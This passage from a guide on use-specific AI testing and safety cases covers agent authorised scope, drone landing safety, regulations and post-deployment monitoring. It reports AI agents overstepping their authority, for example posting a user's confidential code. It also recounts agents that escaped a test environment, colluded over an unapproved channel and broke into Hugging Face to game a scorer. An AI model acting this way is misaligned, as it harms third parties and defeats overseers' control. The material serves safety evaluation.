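| A harmless question produces unacceptable content | Low | Low | Attacks by testers; published benchmarks |

Each rating depends on how the tool will be used. For undetected poor answers, the specialists ask whether the documents contradict each other and how users will judge an answer. For malicious users, they ask whether the public has access and which other systems the tool can reach. A public version of the same tool could therefore get quite different ratings.

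The slides sort the tests into four levels, which need different amounts of access to the system:

- **Model.** Testers compare candidate language models using benchmarks and the developers' model cards.
- **Component.** Testers measure the search and the writing separately. *Context recall* is the share of the relevant passages that the search finds, and *context precision* is, roughly, the share of the passages found that are relevant. *Faithfulness* is how far the passages support the answer.
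- **Capability.** Testers score the whole tool without its users, checking whether answers are correct and relevant. Experts can supply the correct answers for comparison.
- **System.** Testers watch analysts use the tool and see whether they notice and correct bad answers, with and without help from automatic checks.

Good scores at one level don't guarantee good results at the next. Suppose ten passages are relevant to a question about a competitor's new factory, and the search returns eight passages, six of them relevant. Context recall is 60 per cent and context precision is 75 per cent. The answer may be completely faithful to the eight passages and still be wrong if the competitor has cancelled the factory and that news appears only in one of the four relevant passages the search missed.

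The two analysts' tasks probably also need separate ratings, although the slides give only one set. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool writes 200 answers a month for each task and 10 per cent of them are wrong. An analyst with a day to check might catch 80 per cent of the errors, so four wrong answers a month would reach a supervisor. An analyst with five minutes might catch 30 per cent, so 14 would reach senior leaders. These catch rates can only be measured in tests with real analysts, since people using a language model in the medical study by Bean and colleagues did much worse than the model alone.

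Charnetzki and Pomales report no test results, so their ratings illustrate a method and are not evidence about any real tool. They drew the diagram of a single query because even experts found it slow and difficult to list hazards from scratch. They kept to six scenarios because long lists can overwhelm the programme managers and users who have to set priorities for testing, but a team that stops at six could miss a hazard specific to its own mission. The list still shows how the two approaches can be combined. The analysis starts from one use, yet its examples of unacceptable content include information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which developers also look for in capability tests.

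### Authorised scope for agents

In MITRE's sequence, a person reads the answer before any action is taken, but an agent can send an email or delete a file itself. Its mission statement therefore has to define its *authorised scope*, the actions it may take on behalf of whoever gave it the task. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes a similar document, an "Agentic Job Description" that sets an agent's boundaries, operating context and evaluation criteria, though it supports the idea only with conceptual case studies.

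Suppose the rescue service asks an agent to plan battery replacements for its drone. Like the drone, the agent is invented.

| Entry | Battery agent |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Plan next month's battery replacements from the flight logs |
| Finished when | The equipment officer has a list of batteries to replace, with reasons |
| Allowed without asking | Read the logs and the stock list; write a draft plan |
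| Allowed after asking | Order batteries; write to a supplier |
| Never allowed | Change or delete logs; change the drone's flight limits |
| If the task is impossible | Report what is missing and stop |

The entry on logs is there for safety. If the agent deletes records it considers out of date, nobody may notice a failing battery until the drone loses power above a casualty. The service should also block the agent from deleting logs, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the agent following instructions.

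A simple metric is the *out-of-scope rate*, the share of test runs in which the agent takes at least one action outside its scope. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it with an "authorization contract", which lists the instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that would exceed the user's permission. They built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. In one task, the user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the answer but also posts the user's confidential code on the forum.

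Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, attempted every task. This gave 6,864 runs:

| | Stayed within scope | Went out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 74.6% | 17.6% |
| Did not complete it | 6.3% | 1.5% |

A team that measured only completion would report a success rate of 92 per cent, although the agents did the job within their authority in only three-quarters of the runs. Agents that completed more tasks were no better at staying within scope, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

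Testing agents only with attacks would miss part of the problem. In matched pairs of tasks, agents went out of scope in 23.5 per cent of runs when they faced only ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6 per cent when something in the task contained malicious instructions. Tests that count only harmful actions would also miss many violations, since 37 per cent occurred in tasks where overstepping caused no direct harm to safety or privacy.

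The tasks used by Zhang and colleagues derive from known failures and include pressures that may be rarer in everyday work. They therefore don't support the paper's suggestion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. On the other hand, the metric counts only the actions listed in advance, so it can miss other violations. A rescue service would have to estimate its own rate from tasks like those it delegates.

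Agents that consulted the user before finishing went out of scope in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the others. Asking may help, or cautious agents may just ask more. The simulated user replied whenever an agent asked and refused every forbidden proposal, whereas a real equipment officer might be out on a rescue, or approve the tenth request of the day without reading it.

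The wording of an instruction can greatly affect whether an agent oversteps. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also contained the only copy of some passwords. When the instruction spelled out what the agent could touch, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped in the paired scenarios. When the researchers removed that statement and changed nothing else, its rate of overstepping rose to 17.1 per cent. If rescuers will type something as vague as "sort out the batteries", a test with a carefully worded instruction will make the agent look safer than it is. Writing the scope into every instruction may also be an easy safeguard.

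The same study found large differences between frameworks. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had out-of-scope rates of 0.2 to 4.5 per cent, depending on the model, while the other three frameworks ranged from 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands but found much smaller differences, with rates of 18.1 to 19.7 per cent across the three frameworks they tested. OpenHands' advantage may depend on the tasks or on how testers set it up, so a team should test the agent in the framework it will use.

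An agent may also stay within scope only because it isn't capable enough to go outside it. To separate restraint from inability, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, gave eight models the same security tasks with and without limits. When there were limits, the agent could reach the goal only by breaking them. The models completed 12 to 81 per cent of the tasks without limits, and stayed within scope in 34 to 87 per cent of the runs with limits. Models of very similar ability differed widely in how well they kept to the limits, so testers should report both the completion rate and the rate of staying within scope. Caldwell and colleagues treat the violation rates as an upper bound on those in real use, since most real tasks can be completed without breaking the limits.

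An unnecessary email and a deleted log count equally toward the out-of-scope rate. For a safety assessment, the team should link each forbidden action to a hazard and set separate limits for the actions that could hurt somebody.

### When the test itself causes harm

An agent under test has a task, tools and access to real computers, so a test is an operating context with its own hazards. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August. On the same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a separate report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*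 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI says the scorer did not run the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

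Three conditions of the test contributed, and each corresponds to an entry in a mission statement:

- **Some tasks had no known solution.** OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the channel came from this group. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.
- **The test had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products.** The company wanted to find out what the models could do. It later measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure during such tests, and found that the instructions and software used in its products can reduce this more than a hundredfold.
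- **Nobody was in a position to intervene in time.** OpenAI's automatic monitoring of the models' reasoning did not cover these runs. The company believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen agents using an unapproved channel and the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) raises the question of whether test environments can keep pace with more capable models.

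The incident supports part of each side's case in the dispute over assessment. The harm came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release and that was acting outside its task, so an assessment of intended products would not have covered it. But if the hundredfold difference is right, the risk from the same model depended heavily on the conditions in which OpenAI ran it. That figure is OpenAI's own, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in the company's report. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at events between 7 and 13 July. There was too much material for them to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

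OpenAI now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all tests that combine tools with a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop.

A test team can apply the same precautions on a smaller scale by writing a mission statement for the test. For the battery agent, the people at risk would include suppliers and anyone under the drone, so the agent should work on copies of the logs and use a mailbox that can't send anything outside. The test should include a month with missing logs, to see whether the agent reports the gap or invents the data. Someone with the authority to stop the runs should watch them and have a clear rule for when to stop them.

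## Getting the case approved and reopening it when the use changes

After the tests, an approving authority must decide whether people may use the system. For the invented drone, suppose this is the director of the rescue service, who did not attend the trials. She needs a record she can read in an evening, with enough detail for her to challenge the team. Her approval covers only the use described in that record, so the service can later refer to it to judge whether a new use needs a new approval.

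### What goes in the record

The record has five parts:

- the mission statement, with its version number
- the list of hazards and their ratings
- a trace from each hazard to a metric, a limit and a test result
- the metrics the team rejected, with reasons
- the remaining risk, with the name of the person who accepts it

Suppose version 1.2 of mission B, the landing with medical supplies, adds a watcher who holds down a button throughout the descent. If the watcher lets go, the drone climbs. The limit is still one failure in 2,000 occupied landings, but it now applies to both protections failing together. If their failures are independent, the service can meet this limit with a watcher who misses 1 person in 20 and a landing check that misses 1 in 100. The trace might then look like this, with invented results:

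| Hazard | Metric | Limit | Result | Limit met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1: descent with a person within 10 metres | Landing checks that miss somebody, no blanket | 1 in 100 | 0 failures in 300 | Yes |
| B1 | Landing checks that miss somebody under a foil blanket | 1 in 100 | 4 failures in 60 | No |
| B1 | Descents the watcher fails to stop in time | 1 in 20 | 0 failures in 60 | Yes |
| B2: supplies not delivered | Clear spots where the detector marks somebody | 1 in 20 | 6 in 300 | Yes |

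The director should not approve version 1.2 as it stands. She could send the detector back for more training, or approve a narrower version 1.3 in which the casualty lies at least 30 metres from the landing spot. The rescuers would have to agree that they can keep that distance on a real hillside.

For version 1.3, the remaining risk is at most one descent onto a person per 100,000 landings, or one every 500 years at 200 landings a year. The record should add that this figure assumes independent failures. It should also name the director as the person who accepts the risk, because "the service accepts the risk" doesn't identify anyone to ask if the risk turns out to be larger.

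One line is enough to record why each metric was rejected. The team might reject accuracy because it was 95 per cent in both missions even though their dangers differed, and recall per image because detector B scored higher on it without preventing any dangerous orders. Without these notes, a supplier may well offer the same numbers again next year as evidence of safety.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.101, 2024) requires similar material in a programme's test strategy. The strategy must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how the team will derive further metrics for the mission. Testers also need an independent set of test data that shares no items with the training data and is never seen by the developers. For the drone, this means keeping the recordings of the staged landings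 away from the supplier.

### The safety case

A safety case arranges the same material as an argument. Its main claim here is that mission B, version 1.3, is safe enough for the rescue service's own trained callers. Smaller claims support the main claim, and each needs evidence. A third column, beside those for claims and evidence, can list what would undermine each claim. This makes the argument easier to challenge and therefore more useful to a reviewer.

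| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The mission statement describes the real use | Call-out logs; observation of callers at work | Callers bring the drone in at dusk |
| The hazard list covers the ways people could get hurt | STPA; past accidents; review by rescuers | A near miss that fits no listed hazard |
| The limits are strict enough | Calculation from the safety target | People are on the spot at more than 1 landing in 50 |
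| The landing check and the watcher meet their limits | Staged landings, with results for each condition | Failures in a condition that nobody staged |
| The two protections fail independently | Trials of both together in glare and rain | Low sun dazzles the watcher and the camera |
| Somebody will notice if a claim stops being true | Monitoring plan; a rehearsal of it | Nobody reads the logs |

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look harder for support than for problems. A reviewer from outside the team can start with these questions:

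- What happens when the detector reports nothing, and who has agreed to that?
- Can the team start from any hazard and reach a test result, and start from any result and reach a hazard?
- How many independent trials produced each number? (Ten images from each of 300 landings are 300 trials, not 3,000.)
- Which assumption would do the most damage if it were wrong, and how would anyone find out?
- Has the developer seen the test data?
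- What did the team change in the mission statement after it saw the results?
- Who can stop the drone from flying, and on what grounds?

### What the rules ask for

Rules in several fields link approval to a stated use, under different names. The European Union's AI Act calls it the "intended purpose", which is the use a provider specifies for its system, including the context and conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices by their "intended use". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

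Carmakers can use three standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a function works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain.

| Rules | How they define the use | Performance | After approval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
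| US defence | Explicit, well-defined uses; accreditation for a specific use | Metrics derived from mission needs; independent test data | Monitoring plan; criteria that trigger new tests | Manual took effect on 9 December 2024 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended purpose, plus reasonably foreseeable misuse | Metrics and thresholds set in advance to suit the purpose; accuracy declared in the instructions | Monitoring; new assessment after a substantial modification | In force, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
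| US medical devices | Intended use, judged partly from labels and advertising | Evidence that the device is safe and effective for that use | New submission for a major change of use; planned model changes can be agreed in advance | Binding |
| European aviation | Concept of operations and operating conditions | Metrics linked to the safety assessment | Continuing safety assessment in operation | Proposed |
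| Road vehicles | Intended function and foreseeable misuse | The company justifies its own criteria | Monitoring in the field | Published standards, voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |

The two European dates come from an amending law that took effect in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A company that planned for the original August 2026 date has more time, but it will still need the same metrics and definition of purpose.

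A company's advertising helps determine a product's intended use under both the European AI rules and the US medical rules. A drone maker whose manual excludes crowds but whose promotional film shows a landing at a festival would have trouble arguing that it didn't intend the drone to be used near crowds.

None of these rules sets a required recall for a detector, and a single figure is unlikely to suit every use. But the AI Act requires tests of high-risk systems to use metrics that suit the intended purpose, so a company can't simply choose the metric on which its product does best. An assessor could object to accuracy as the metric for a landing check, even if the declared figure is 95 per cent.

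The defence manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods mature. A military team that wants to test a language model or an agent therefore has to develop its own procedure.

### Ten defence projects in practice

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026, reviews how the Department of Defense applies its policy on "Responsible AI". The policy is based on six principles, set out in a 2021 memo, that cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring.

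GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025 and produced these counts:

- Six offices had identified operational risks in their project, and four had not.
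- Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the principles.
- Seven said that they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know.
- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

The three "don't know" answers are a concern because monitoring is hard to add late. It requires installing sensors, keeping logs and paying people to read them. The four offices that had identified no operational risks may have had low-risk projects or may not have looked yet.

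KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which carries an NPR report, quotes Alissa Czyz, the director of GAO's review, as saying that the principles come from a memo and not a department instruction. GAO's findings are therefore not a count of broken rules. Czyz also said that some of the projects were at an early stage.

GAO looked at only ten of the 378 AI projects the department had reported by February 2026, and it cautions that ten cases can't show how widely the findings apply. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, a result of 3 out of 10 would be consistent with a true share between about 7 and 65 per cent. The answers are also the offices' own accounts of their work. They show that some projects have gaps, but not how common the gaps are or whether any project chose metrics that suit its mission.

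The review suggests some causes. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division that supports the policy had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete in April. Six of the ten offices said that sharing resources and good practice would help them. The blog Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) notes a complaint in an Air Force response that suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent about their data or algorithms. A test team can't fill in its record without that information, so the defence manual calls for testers to help write the contract and secure access to the training data, the models and the training methods.

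Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". GAO argues that responsible practice speeds up adoption, because soldiers will use a system sooner if they trust it. Neither side offers measurements. Whichever is right, the strategy Hegseth issued that January directs the department to measure what new AI capabilities do for the mission, so teams need to define the mission.

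### What reopens the case

An approval can go out of date without anyone touching the model. At least five kinds of change should send the record back to the approver:

| Change | What it can invalidate | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| New user group | Reaction times; how well people check the output | Callers from another service get ten minutes' training instead of an hour |
| New place | Base rates, exposure and test conditions | Landings on a beach |
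| New adversary | Every average miss rate | Police search for somebody who is hiding |
| New model version | Any result from the old version | The supplier shrinks the network to save battery power |
| More automation | Time to react; who can intervene | The service drops the watcher |

An average miss rate doesn't hold when people try to evade the detector. A lost walker is under a foil blanket only by chance, but a fugitive who learns that the detector can't detect people under foil will use it every time, and recall for that person falls from 90 per cent to nearly zero. The manual's tests for military systems therefore include deliberate attempts to evade the model and to corrupt its data.

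Small changes to a model are also a reason to reopen the case. The manual notes that developers can train twice on the same data and get two different models. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for other hardware. A version number should therefore identify the trained parameters, the surrounding code and the hardware.

More automation usually makes the limits stricter. Without the watcher, the drone's landing check would have to meet the whole limit by itself, and the service would again need to stage 6,000 landings without a failure instead of 300.

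### Deciding which evidence carries over

Starting again after every change would waste good evidence, and keeping everything would be reckless. The team can use this procedure:

1. Write the new mission statement and mark each entry that differs from the approved one.
2. Repeat the hazard analysis for the marked entries, and look for hazards that were impossible before.
3. Recalculate the limits with the new base rates and exposure.
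4. For each old result, list the conditions it depends on. Keep the result if none has changed. Otherwise recalculate it, check it with a small test, or repeat the full test.
5. Take the revised case to the approver, who accepts the new remaining risk by name.

Suppose the coastguard wants to use the drone to deliver supplies to lifeguards on beaches:

| Evidence from mission B | Decision | Reason |
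|---|---|---|
| The loaded drone stops within two seconds | Keep | Same drone, load and wind limit |
| The component must report anyone within 16 metres | Recalculate | Children run towards the drone; at 4 metres a second the distance becomes 26 metres |
| The landing check may fail at 1 occupied landing in 100 | Recalculate | Somebody is on the spot at 1 landing in 5, not 1 in 50 |
| The watcher misses at most 1 person in 20 | Check with a small test | Lifeguards do the same task but have more people to watch |
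| No failures in 300 staged landings | Repeat | Sand, glare and people in swimwear are new to the detector |

In the third row, people are on the spot ten times as often, so the two protections together must fail at no more than 1 occupied landing in 20,000. If the lifeguard still misses 1 person in 20, the landing check can miss no more than 1 in 1,000. To show that it does, the coastguard needs 3,000 staged landings without a failure. It might decide before anyone flies to fence off a landing spot instead.

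A small test can reliably reveal only a large change. If a protection fails one time in ten in the new setting, 30 trials have a 96 per cent chance of showing at least one failure, but the chance falls to 26 per cent if it fails one time in 100. The team should therefore use small tests only where it has good reason to expect the old result to hold.

Evidence from simulation needs particular care because, according to the Department of Defense, a simulator accredited for ordinary software needs further testing before anyone uses it for machine learning. A trained model can react to fine detail in the simulated images that people and ordinary programs ignore. This testing may be expensive, and the simulator may still fail.

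For a new model version, the team can run the old and new models on the same stored images and look at each case where the results differ. Suppose the old model finds 950 of 1,000 people and the new one finds 960. The new model might have found 30 people whom the old one missed and missed 20 whom the old one found. If those 20 are all lying on the ground, the new version is worse for mission B, although its recall is higher.

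Some developers release a new model every few weeks, so a full review each time would be impractical. The team and the approver can agree beforehand which changes need only the stored tests and which need new trials. The FDA's advance agreements on planned changes work this way, and the Department of Defense likewise treats deciding which revised models to revalidate as part of accreditation. Stored tests become less reliable if the supplier learns which versions passed, because it will gradually fit the model to them. The team should therefore keep adding new cases, as the defence manual also recommends for independent test data.

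### Monitoring after fielding

These reviews begin only if somebody notices the change. The defence manual requires a monitoring plan to identify changes in the design or the surroundings that may call for more testing. Testers also have to help operators detect when incoming data drift from the test data, and support ways to return the system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

Some checks can run automatically. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose one for a car that parks itself. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace it back to conditions that the car can measure, such as light, rain and its own speed. They then divide each condition into numerical bands. Fog, for example, has five bands, and the densest covers visibility below 60 metres.

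As the car drives, its sensors supply the current values. A *Bayesian network*, which links events through conditional probabilities, combines these values with the uncertainty about the model and its training data. It estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and gives a variance that shows how uncertain the estimate is. The car could then slow down in thick fog even if the detector's own scores stayed high.

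Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the limits automatically, with a program that learns rules from simulated drives. Their example shows why a person should review the rules. At over 57 kilometres an hour in heavy rain, one pair of rules accepts visibility below about 2.6 kilometres and rejects better visibility. A reviewer would want to know why worse visibility counts as safer. The reason may be that the simulated drives contained too few such cases.

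A car or drone can check only what its sensors measure. It can't tell whether callers have stopped keeping people behind the line, so the rescue service needs slower checks as well:

| What to check | How often | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Light, wind and slope | Every landing, automatically | The drone does not descend; rescuers carry the supplies |
| Attempts to land outside the ODD | Monthly, from the logs | Find out why; retrain callers or reopen the case |
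| Landings with somebody on the spot | Continuously, from recorded video | Reopen the case at eight in a year |
| The watcher's reaction | Two unannounced drills a year, with an empty landing spot | Retrain, or suspend landings |
| Contact with a person, or a near miss | At once | Suspend landings until the director has reviewed it |

The limit of eight is a compromise between needless reviews and missed changes. The safety case is based on somebody being on the spot at 1 landing in 50, or 4 of the 200 landings a year. If that is still true, chance alone will produce eight or more in about one year in twenty. If callers have stopped keeping people back and the average has risen to 10 a year, the service will reach eight in about 78 per cent of years. A limit of ten would cause fewer needless reviews, but the service would reach it in only about 54 per cent of those years.

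A volunteer has to count these people on the video. If the service relied on the detector's own marks, the count would leave out everyone the detector missed, and a detector that was getting worse could make the landing spot look emptier.

The service has to monitor the assumptions behind its target rate rather than wait for accidents, because at that rate it expects one descent onto a person in 500 years. The director can also give the approval an end date, such as twelve months after she signs. If nobody has done the checks by then, the drone stops landing until somebody has.
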